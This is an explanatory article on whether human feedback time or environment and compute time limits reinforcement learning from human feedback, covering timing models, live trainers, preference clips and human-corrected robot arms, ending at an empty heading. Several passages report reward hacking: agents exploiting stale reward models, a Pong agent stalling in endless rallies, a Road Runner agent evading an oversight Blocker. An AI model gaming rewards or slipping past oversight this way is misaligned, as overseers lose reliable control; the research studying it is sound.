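# Human judgment time and environment time in feedback-driven learning: which one limits training

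## How a training loop divides its time between people and machines

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. A program can supply the score in a board game or a coding exercise, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write such a program, so people have to judge what the system did. Training then has to wait both for the system to act and for people to judge, and either can take longer.

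The *environment* is whatever the system acts in, such as a game, a simulator, a software sandbox or the physical world. The *policy* is the rule being trained, which turns what the system has observed so far into its next action. An episode, or *rollout*, is one recorded attempt at a task, though engineers also use "rollout" for the stage of training that produces the attempts. Before each attempt, a *reset* returns the environment to a starting state. A line of code can reset a game, but a person may have to reset a robot arm's workspace, for example by retrieving a part the arm dropped under the table.

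Human feedback is often a *preference label*, a person's choice of the better of two outputs, such as two chatbot answers or two clips of a robot moving. Because people cannot label everything a system does, developers fit a *reward model* to the labels, a second model that predicts human judgments and can score far more behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to score well on the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe for language models in three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, then have the language model generate answers and adjust it according to the reward model's scores. Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks that an automatic scorer can grade, for example by running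 software tests.

The reward model exists largely to save people time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that reinforcement learning could take weeks of real time to learn a single Atari game, which made human feedback on every interaction impractical. In the paper's scheme, the user trains the reward model at the same time as the reward model trains the agent.

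### A timing model

Suppose that one round of training consists of E episodes of e seconds each, on P environments running in parallel. W people make J judgments at h seconds each, and updating the system takes U seconds. If the stages run one after another, the round takes

Ee/P + Jh/W + U

seconds. If the stages overlap completely, it takes about as long as the largest of the three terms. Adding up the rounds gives the *wall-clock time*, the elapsed time from the start of training to its end.

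In a hypothetical training run, 10 parallel environments complete a total of 1,000 episodes of 60 seconds each, one person makes 200 judgments of 30 seconds each, and updates take 600 seconds. The environments and the person each need 6,000 seconds.

| Set-up | Stages in sequence | Stages overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 environments, 1 person | 12,600 s | 6,000 s |
| 20 environments, 1 person | 9,600 s | 6,000 s |
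| 10 environments, 2 people | 9,600 s | 6,000 s |
| 20 environments, 2 people | 6,600 s | 3,000 s |

If the person judges only after the environments finish, doubling the number of environments saves 3,000 seconds. If the two overlap, doubling the environments saves no time, because the person still needs 6,000 seconds. Adding a second person but no environments also saves no time, because the environments are then slower than the people.

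The same example shows why the *human-to-machine time ratio*, hours of human time divided by hours of environment interaction, is a poor guide to delay on its own. The person works for 6,000 seconds and the ten environments run for a combined 60,000, a ratio of one to ten, yet the person accounts for 48% of the sequential round. This is because running the environments in parallel shortens the elapsed time without reducing total machine time, and a single judge's work can't be shortened that way.

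Published timings show how much the terms vary. *FlashSAC* (2026), which presents a method for robot control, divides a run's time into environment interaction and algorithm updates and adds the two. It has no human term because nobody judges anything during such a run. In simple simulated tasks, the updates can take longer than the interaction. *RL-IF* (2026) gives seconds per round for six of these tasks, and in all six, training took longer than collecting experience. For a one-legged hopping robot, each round took 26.45 seconds of training and 1.06 seconds of collecting experience.

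Language models that reason at length tend to show the opposite pattern, because for them acting means generating long texts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into rollout (generating the text), reward evaluation, policy update and copying the new weights to the machines that generate text. Human judgment, where there is any, belongs under reward evaluation. In the paper's measurements, rollout took 49% of the average step, and 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. Earlier studies cited in the paper put the share at roughly 70% to over 90%.

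Physical robots change the division of time again, since they can't run faster than real time. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports a training run for a simulated running robot that took about 3.5 hours on four processor cores and would have taken about 111 hours on hardware. Preliminary training of a fall-recovery policy for a simulated four-legged robot involved 17,723 falls. A simulator resets itself with almost no effort, but if a person needed half a minute to put a real robot back on its feet, those falls would take about 148 hours of human time, not counting the time spent judging attempts.

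Real systems fall between the two formulas. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) breaks down the time for a run of 113 training steps on eight graphics processors, with rollouts and updates overlapping. Updating took 12.69 hours, and waiting for rollouts and rewards took 12.94. The run would have taken about 13 hours if these two stages had overlapped completely, and 25.6 hours if they had run one after the other. It took 24.06 hours, much closer to the sequential figure.

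Overlap also reduces quality, because the environments keep producing attempts with the old policy during the update, and those attempts enter training after the policy has changed. Gholipour and colleagues call this gap policy lag, and systems that overlap their stages must limit it or correct for it. A slow human judge creates the same problem, because the system may have already dropped a behaviour by the time the judge's verdict on it arrives.

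### The ceiling that human time sets

Amdahl's law, from computer design, gives the limit on how much a sequence of stages can speed up when only some of them get faster. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl considered computers that split their work among many processors. He observed that data housekeeping made up about 40% of the instructions executed and appeared to be sequential. He concluded that effort on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly the same factor.

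Applied to training, the law reads as follows. Let people account for a share f of the sequential time, and let everything else become s times faster. The whole round then becomes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/f. In the invented example f is 0.48, so infinitely fast environments and instant updates would speed up the round by a factor of 2.1 at most. If people took 90% of the time, the ceiling would be 1.11.

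Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but computer scientists have long objected that people who get a bigger machine tend to give it a bigger problem. The same objection applies to training. With 20 environments instead of 10, a team could run 2,000 episodes rather than 1,000 in the same 6,000 seconds and keep the 200 judgments. The system would then have twice as much experience per judgment, but elapsed time doesn't measure whether that experience makes it any better.

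### Time, money and quality

"Bottleneck" can therefore mean at least three things: the stage that sets the elapsed time, the stage that costs the most money, or the input that would improve the result most if increased by one unit. These can differ within the same loop. In the overlapping version of the example, the person and the environments take the same elapsed time. If the person costs $30 an hour and each simulated environment costs 10 cents an hour, the judgments cost $50 and the environments $1.67, so human time accounts for nearly all of the bill. If the environments were robots at $20 an hour, they would cost $333, more than the judgments.

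Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the resources needed to reach a chosen level of quality, and they warn that wall-clock time, processor-hours, generated text and money "are not interchangeable". A method can generate less text and still lengthen the run. It can also use fewer resources in each round but need more rounds.

The value of one more unit of feedback is the hardest of the three to measure, because it takes several training runs with different amounts of feedback. Ye and Benton (2026) made this comparison in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained a small language model to write short stories, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. They first measured the full gain from training directly on the expert's scores for roughly 100,000 stories. They then had the expert write critiques of fewer stories,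 fitted a reward model to the critiques, and updated it at intervals. This method recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, and all of it with 3 times fewer. On those figures, the full gain took nearly seven times as much expert feedback as the first 80%.

That ratio is rough. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they attribute most of the shortfall in the runs with less feedback to unstable training, which better settings might fix. The content of the feedback also mattered, and counting judgments or hours of judging doesn't capture it. In one test, they discarded the critiques and fitted the reward model to the expert's numerical scores alone. Within 200 steps of each refresh, the story-writing model learned to raise its predicted score while the expert's actual score fell.

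### Hands-on time and attendance time

*Human time* here means person-hours spent judging, correcting, demonstrating, labelling, resetting or watching. Watching complicates the count because the person must pay attention without acting. *Hands-on time* is the time the person spends acting, for example steering a robot or choosing between two answers. *Attendance time* is all the time the person must be present and attentive, including time spent only watching.

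Hands-on time and attendance time are nearly equal for preference labels, since a labeller can leave when the queue is empty. With robots they can differ widely. Researchers who let an operator take over a robot during training usually report an *intervention rate*, the share of robot steps under human control. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a study of robot hands inserting pegs into holes, human and autonomous steps last equally long, so the rate is also the fraction of interaction time that the operator spends in control. The rate measures only hands-on time. If an operator steers for 10% of an hour-long session and watches for the rest, hands-on time is 6 minutes and attendance time is 60. The ratio of human to machine time is then 0.1 using hands-on time and 1 using attendance time.

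A falling intervention rate may therefore not reduce the time an operator has to be present. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that methods of this kind generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and produce the correction. Its own system gives the timing, the correction and the return of control to a software agent, but keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. That can cut hands-on time sharply, but attendance time falls only if the person standing by can stop watching. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, blame "the need for constant vigilance" for limits on how long and at what scale such training can run, citing fatigue, delay and cost. This is an argument for their operator-free method, not a measurement. When an operator has to keep watching, h, the seconds per judgment in the timing model, can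 understate the time that person contributes by a factor of ten.

### Christiano's "Efficient feedback"

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the underlying problem before RLHF was in wide use, in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. He had probably written it by early 2016, since Arbital lists it in the index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and the AI Alignment Forum's page for that blog was last updated on 2 February 2016. "AI control" was his term for what most researchers now call alignment, making AI systems do what their users intend.

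Christiano starts from image classification, where researchers label a set of pictures once and train many models on it. He then considers a system that answers questions. Researchers could collect human answers and train the system to imitate them, but then even a good answer gets no credit if it differs from the human one. The system also learns to answer as a person would, when it might do better in its own way. People could instead score the system's own answers. Those scores fit the task better, but they are specific to one system. A different system gives different answers, and so does the same system after more training, so people must keep giving new feedback for as long as training continues.

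Christiano argues that the expense of human feedback restricts which safety methods anyone can try. He thinks that more human involvement generally makes a system easier to control, and several of the methods he favoured need a great deal of it. One was counterfactual oversight. *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a Future of Life Institute grant summary, describes this as shaping a system's behaviour by what a human operator would have done if involved. If feedback is expensive, such methods are hard to test and lose out to methods that involve people less, whatever their merits.

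The essay lists three remedies. *Learning to give feedback* means training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the main system, with both learning in parallel. *Active learning* means asking people only about the cases likely to teach the system most. *Semi-supervised learning* means combining scarce feedback with plentiful other data, labelled and unlabelled. All three are meant to lower J, the number of judgments needed to reach a given quality, but none makes individual judgments faster.

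It has become standard practice to train a reward model to give feedback. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes how researchers used one in 2017 to teach a simulated robot a backflip with less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. But a reward model still needs fresh human judgments. Leike and colleagues report that when it stops receiving feedback, agents learn to exploit it, and the predicted score rises while actual performance collapses. More recent systems therefore keep people involved during training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update both the reward model and the language model as people's choices arrive.

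Ye and Benton tested two active-learning rules in one setting. One rule chose the stories on which the reward model's own grades varied most, and the other chose those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither improved the reward model's agreement with the expert compared with random choice. The pool held only about 100 stories and the expert was itself a model, so the result does not rule out gains at larger scale.

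Ye and Benton also distinguish two difficulties in *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems on work that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Much of the research, including experiments in which AI systems debate before a human judge, concerns work too difficult for any person to assess. Ye and Benton focus on work that experts could assess if models produced it more slowly. In a companion essay on Arbital, Christiano wrote that it seemed fine for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in a few seconds. That may be tolerable for a single important decision, but at two days each, the 200 judgments in the invented example would take 400 person-days for one round of training.

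## Video games and simulated robots: live scoring and short clips

Christiano's essay allowed for judgments that take days, but in the early experiments with games and small robots, people judged within a second or two, while the system was still acting. One person watched one system at normal speed, so every hour of environment interaction took an hour of the person's attendance time. In the timing model, environment time and attendance time are then the same, and neither a faster simulator nor more copies of the game would shorten training.

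### Live trainers

The best-known early method is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in the late 2000s. A trainer watches the system act and signals approval or disapproval. The system uses these signals to learn a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer would score action a in situation s, and it takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't look ahead, because the trainer's score should already reflect an action's later consequences. This helps explain why minutes of training can be enough.

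In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that trainers score the same action differently depending on how the system has been behaving, contrary to another of TAMER's assumptions. They asked online participants to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones, scoring each step from −50 to 50. In the last round every dog took the same route, which was acceptable but not the shortest. Participants apparently scored the dog's improvement. Their average score for its first step was +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly until then, −18.3 if it had already been taking the acceptable route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

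MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the total future reward to expect after taking action a, and V is the total to expect if the system follows its current policy. Once the system takes a good action every time, Q and V are equal and the advantage is zero. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, and silence changes nothing. The trainer can thus stop praising a behaviour that the system has learned, which saves hands-on time.

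TAMER doesn't allow this, because it treats each signal as an example of the score to predict, so weak praise lowers the prediction. In one test, the researchers taught a robot to stay still when it saw a ball by giving it many quick rewards. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove off. With COACH, the same wheeled robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each, including the time to check that the behaviour worked. However, the trainer was one of the researchers, and the team had built the robot's image features by hand.

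*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced hand-built features with a neural network that takes the game screen as input. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play the Atari game Bowling and gave roughly 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the programs outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine programs ended up playing better than their trainers. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. In earlier published results, such algorithms failed at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the game gives points so rarely.

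Part of this speed came from machine time before the session, when the researchers trained the network's image-processing layers on random play. This left far fewer parameters to learn from the trainer's feedback. They also stored and reused every feedback signal, so the program updated itself every 10 steps even though a new signal arrived about every 25. The 15 minutes exclude the time each trainer spent beforehand playing two games and then practising giving feedback for 10 minutes with an experimenter present.

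### Correcting for reaction delay

Bowling ran at about 20 steps a second, so a signal half a second late arrives ten steps after the action it refers to. COACH accounts for this delay by shifting each signal back by a fixed number of steps. On the wheeled robot, which made a decision every 33 milliseconds, the shift was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. COACH also keeps a fading record of recent actions, so one signal can strengthen or weaken a whole sequence.

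Deep TAMER spreads each signal over a window of time instead. For a signal at time t_f and an action that lasted from t_s to t_e, the weight is

w = ∫ f(t) dt, taken from t_f − t_e to t_f − t_s,

where f(t) is the assumed probability distribution of the trainer's delay. The network then learns by minimising w(Ĥ(s, a) − h)², where h is the trainer's score. Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. An action lasting 50 milliseconds within that window gets a weight of about 0.013, and one outside it gets none.

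Training went worse with a distribution concentrated on short delays. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, typically 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The delay therefore included time for the outcome to appear, which a faster trainer couldn't have shortened.

Some researchers changed the system's behaviour to suit the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to Minecraft, where an agent learned tasks from screen images in 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. Each step lasted just over a second, so shifting the feedback by one step was enough to account for the trainer's reaction time. The agent always took the action with the highest probability under its current policy. The theory behind the algorithm calls for some random variation, but the researchers judged that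 erratic actions would be too hard for a trainer to assess.

Most of these studies involved fewer than ten trainers, often the researchers themselves. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, recruited 50 people with no training in the tasks or algorithms. Each person scored an agent continuously for 10 minutes by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. The system shifted the scores back by 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games, and added them to the game's own rewards. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the person's scores, then replaced the person for another 10 minutes. This lowered the ratio of human time to machine time from 1 to 0.5.

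In the maze games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent, its success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human feedback. It also matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. In bowling the methods performed about equally. Zhang, Ji and colleagues didn't test having the person keep scoring for the second 10 minutes, so it is unknown how much quality was lost by replacing the person.

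Everyone gave the same amount of feedback, but its value varied. People who did better on a set of cognitive tests, such as rotating shapes mentally, tended to train better agents. The strength of this relationship is unclear because the paper reports a correlation coefficient of 7.522, and correlation coefficients can't exceed 1. A follow-up method, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), converts the live scores into preferences for the agent to learn from.

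### Blocking harmful actions

In all of these experiments, the agent could make mistakes and learn from the trainer's reaction. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn without ever making certain mistakes. They defined a "catastrophe" for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

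A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. After 4 to 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the agent for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. If the person supervised for 4.5 hours, that was 16% to 27% of the total run.

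In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well and caused no catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents without further human time, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. When the researchers penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was and had to enter it again to relearn.

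The method worked less well in Road Runner, where a player who dies at the right moment can repeat the first level and earn more points than on the second. After 16 million frames with an early version of the Blocker, the agent found a way to do this that the Blocker missed, by waiting in the top right corner for its pursuer. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The final rate was 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Correcting the labels probably helped far more than another 20 minutes of watching the agent would have.

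Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time that the method needs:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

Here t_human is the time a person takes per observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker must see in training, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. The researchers assume that t_human can't fall below about 0.1 seconds, so most of the possible savings come from reducing the other two terms.

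The formula also shows that a better agent can take more human time to supervise. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had avoided the zone that well from the start, a person would have had to watch non-stop for about 110 days, or about 330 eight-hour working days, to see 120 catastrophes. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to harder games.

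They suggested having the agent look for dangers early, while it still makes many mistakes, or calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar state. But a program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so building it is nearly as hard as building the Blocker. *UniIntervene++* applies a related idea to robots.

### Short clips and a reward model

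A live trainer has to watch everything the system does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to judge only a small sample of the system's behavior and used a reward model to score the rest. Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then saw pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called the two equal or said they couldn't compare them. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

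The reward model gives every step of play a predicted reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these rewards over two clips, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into scores, gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other in the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes slip even when one clip is obviously better.

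Three processes run at once. In the first, the agent plays and learns to increase its predicted reward. The second picks pairs of clips from recent play and sends them to a person. The third refits the reward model to all the answers so far and passes the new version to the agent. None has to wait for the others, so a slow answer doesn't halt the game.

The researchers first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the real reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons produced mixed results. Most agents improved substantially, but the Q\*bert agent failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat one trained with the standard algorithm on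 the game's own score. Agents rarely pass another car by chance in Enduro, and people gave them credit for getting closer.

The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward function existed, giving the feedback themselves. The backflip in OpenAI's account took 900 comparisons, and a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800. Each behaviour took less than an hour of human time.

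### The bottleneck in an Atari run

Each Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 timesteps per second. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-timestep clips, which came to 275,000 timesteps altogether. They therefore saw about 5 hours of play, or 0.55% of the run. Christiano and colleagues put the share at less than 1% in their preprint and at about 0.1% in the published abstract, which also covers the robot tasks.

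| Measure, per Atari run | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Play watched or generated | about 5 hours | about 926 hours |
| Working time | about 5 hours | about 24 hours |
| Cost in 2017 | about $36 | about $25 |

Machine time limited how quickly training finished. Training took a day, and one person could finish the labelling in that time. Only the first 500 comparisons added to the elapsed time, because the researchers collected them before the agent began to learn. At 3 to 5 seconds each, these would have taken one person 25 to 42 minutes. Extra labellers would have saved time only on this first batch, and the hardware would have had to be about five times faster before a single labeller slowed training.

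Labelling cost $36, or 59% of the $61 total, and computing cost the other $25. Christiano and colleagues based the labelling cost on the US minimum wage and counted only the hours spent labelling, so recruiting and checking contractors would have added to it. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as people. A live trainer would have had to watch all 926 hours, which would have cost about $6,700 at the same wage.

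How much additional labels helped depended on the game. The researchers measured this with artificial labels, which a program generated from the true score. With 3,300 of these labels, agents in Pong and BeamRider performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Agents in Breakout and Space Invaders improved but never reached that level. On the robot tasks, doubling the labels from 700 to 1,400 gave slightly better results than training on the true reward. This may be because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success.

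On most Atari games, labels from real people worked about as well as the same number of artificial labels or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer artificial labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be due to mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and contractors' uneven pace of work. When many answers arrive together, they all concern the same stage of the agent's learning, and other stages get few. The timing of human work can therefore affect the result even when it doesn't delay the run.

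### Limits on the saving

The five hours of labelling had to be spread across training. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label early, the reward model learned only part of the task, and the agent exploited what the model had missed. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. To prevent this, somebody has to be available throughout the day of training, even if they work for only a few hours. The researchers asked for labels most often at the beginning and halved the rate each time the amount of play doubled.

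Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so shortening them saved almost no time. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips.

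The method also tried to choose informative questions by training three reward models and showing people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this made the results worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that this selection brought no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates, so they chose clips at random.

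One reason may be that the questions hardest for the reward model are also hard for people. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, noticed that pairs chosen by disagreement often looked identical to their users, for example when a robot's joints differed only slightly. They let users skip such pairs and added more random ones. In their tests with artificial labels, where a program can detect any difference, choosing by disagreement helped on some tasks and had no effect on others. Such tests can overstate how much time a selection rule would save real people.

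Ibarz and colleagues pointed to a more basic limit, that preferences convey only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour. This figure fits the answering times above. A person who takes 3 to 5 seconds per answer gives 720 to 1,200 answers an hour, and each answer carries at most about one bit, or less when it is predictable or mistaken.

Their remedy was to have a person play the game first, so that the agent could imitate these demonstrations before improving through preferences. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, although most runs used artificial labels. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from preferences alone because it never reached the parts of the game where a person's choices would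 have helped. In Enduro, the demonstrator played rather poorly, and the demonstrations made the agent worse.

### Measuring human minutes

Most of this research measures human effort by the number of labels, but a label can take one second or thirty. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, compared methods by minutes of human time instead. Their interface shows 2,000 states of a simulated robot as points on a map, with similar states close together. The user draws loops around groups of similar states and ranks the groups from worst to best. The program treats every state in a higher group as better than every state in a lower one, so ranking five groups of 50 states would produce 25,000 comparisons.

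The researchers measured how much human time this method needed to match the best result of ordinary comparisons. For a robot arm reaching towards a point, it took 1,330 seconds instead of 3,345, a reduction by a factor of about 2.5. For a two-legged robot learning to stand on its head, it took 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489, a factor of about 7.

Most of the users in these experiments were simulated. Real people tested the interface on two of the three tasks, and the researchers estimated the time per ranking from a few timed rounds. The simulated users of the ordinary method never made a mistake and took only 3 seconds per comparison, which favoured that method. But they compared single frames, which Christiano and colleagues had found less useful than clips. The ranking method works only when a single frame shows whether the robot is succeeding, so it could not have taught the backflip.

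Zhang, Carroll and colleagues needed around 6 hours of computing to reach a reasonable result, compared with 22 to 30 minutes of human time for the two results above. They call human time the main practical bottleneck and the cost of computing negligible by comparison, which may be true of money but not of elapsed time. Because they aimed to save human time, they accept that ranking groups may require more robot experience than ordinary comparisons do.

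Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of questions by first training the reward model on earlier tasks. A model that has learned what counts as opening a window or a drawer needs fewer answers to learn about a door. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, their method generally matched an earlier one, PEBBLE, with one-twentieth of the labels. PEBBLE used 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer. At 3 to 5 seconds per label, a person would need 21 to 35 hours to provide them, and between one and two hours to provide one-twentieth as many.

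The earlier tasks also needed labels. The researchers used reward functions they already had to generate 6,000 labels for each of 250 task variations, or 1.5 million in total. A person answering every 3 seconds would have needed 1,250 hours to label them all. The method therefore saves human time when such reward functions exist, or when enough new tasks follow to make up for the initial labeling time.

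With so few questions to answer, real people could train the robots. One experienced user completed four tasks in about 22, 28, 45 and 60 minutes. On the robot-arm tasks, this user skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately than with PEBBLE, probably because the pre-trained reward model led the robot to handle objects early, which made the clips easier to tell apart. In a further test with four users, results began to decline when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

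Hejna and Sadigh note that they cannot fully separate answering time from training time. The user trained four agents at once on one computer, and questions arrived at intervals. The 28 minutes for the second task, moving a simulated two-jointed arm to a target, therefore include time spent waiting for questions. In the test with four users, each agent received 48 answers on this task. If the first user also gave 48 answers to each of the four agents, at 3 to 5 seconds per answer, answering took only 10 to 16 of the 28 minutes.

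## One robot arm with one person correcting it

A physical arm can't run faster than real time, so an hour of training with one arm and one person takes about an hour of that person's attendance time, as it did for TAMER's live trainers. Somebody usually has to stand beside the arm to keep it from breaking things, free it when it gets stuck and put the parts back for the next attempt.

Since the person has to be there anyway, researchers have looked for more useful work for them than scoring the robot. In most recent systems, the person watches the robot practise and takes over the controls when it goes wrong.

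### HIL-SERL

The best-known system of this kind is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It uses camera images and readings from the robot's own sensors to train one or two arms for tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard.

The operator first builds an automatic scorer. They steer the robot through the task about 10 times with a hand controller and press a button when it succeeds. This takes about 5 minutes and gives roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. An image classifier trained on these examples then decides whether each attempt has succeeded, usually with over 95% accuracy. Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, choosing an action ten times a second, and the operator can take over at any moment.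 A script or the operator resets the task between attempts.

HIL-SERL keeps the demonstrations and corrections in one store and all the experience from practice, including the corrections, in another. Each training batch draws equally from both, so a small amount of human control has a large influence. From these batches the system learns Q(s, a), which is again the expected future reward. The learning target for each step is

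r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. With γ = 0.97 and a reward of 1 for success, an action n steps before success is worth about 0.97ⁿ. This favours speed. Inserting the memory card in 4.8 seconds is worth 0.23 at the start of the attempt, and inserting it in 8.3 seconds is worth 0.08.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning. For ten of the twelve tasks below, they used HG-DAgger, which also collects corrections during practice but only copies them, with the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of corrections as HIL-SERL. For Jenga and pan flipping, where the fast movements make correction impractical, they trained the imitation policies on 50 and 200 demonstrations. The third column converts the reported robot steps into minutes.

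| Task | Training (min) | Robot steps (min) | Imitation success | Seconds per attempt, imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 90 | 53 | 29% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive | 60 | 35 | 79% | 6.7 / 3.3 |
| USB plug | 150 | 83 | 26% | 13.4 / 6.7 |
| Cable clip | 75 | 47 | 95% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side | 120 | 52 | 77% | 6.5 / 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side | 105 | 60 | 79% | 5.0 / 2.4 |
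| Shelf, top | 60 | 30 | 35% | 8.9 / 2.4 |
| Car dashboard | 120 | 60 | 41% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Object handover | 150 | 72 | 79% | 16.1 / 13.6 |
| Timing belt | 360 | 180 | 2% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
| Jenga block, with a whip | 75 | 17 | 8% | not reported |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 60 | 42 | 46% | 3.9 / 3.8 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on every task, while imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours, except for the timing belt task, which took 6 hours. On most tasks the two methods received about the same human input, so the gain came from how the algorithm used it. Luo and colleagues point out that a robot that only copies corrections also copies their inconsistencies and cannot become faster than its operator.

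Robot steps took up only about half of the training time (12.2 of 23.75 hours). The rest went on resets, other scripted movements, planned stops and computation. In the Jenga task, the robot made 500 attempts of 2 seconds each in 75 minutes, or one every 9 seconds. The operator presumably spent most of the other 7 seconds judging the result and resetting the tower, since this task had neither an automatic scorer nor a scripted reset. If the whip strokes had taken no time at all, the run would have been only 22% shorter.

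Luo and colleagues also trained robots without corrections, giving them 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and from 100% to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% on pan flipping. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robots learned none of the three tasks.

### Credit for the operator's work

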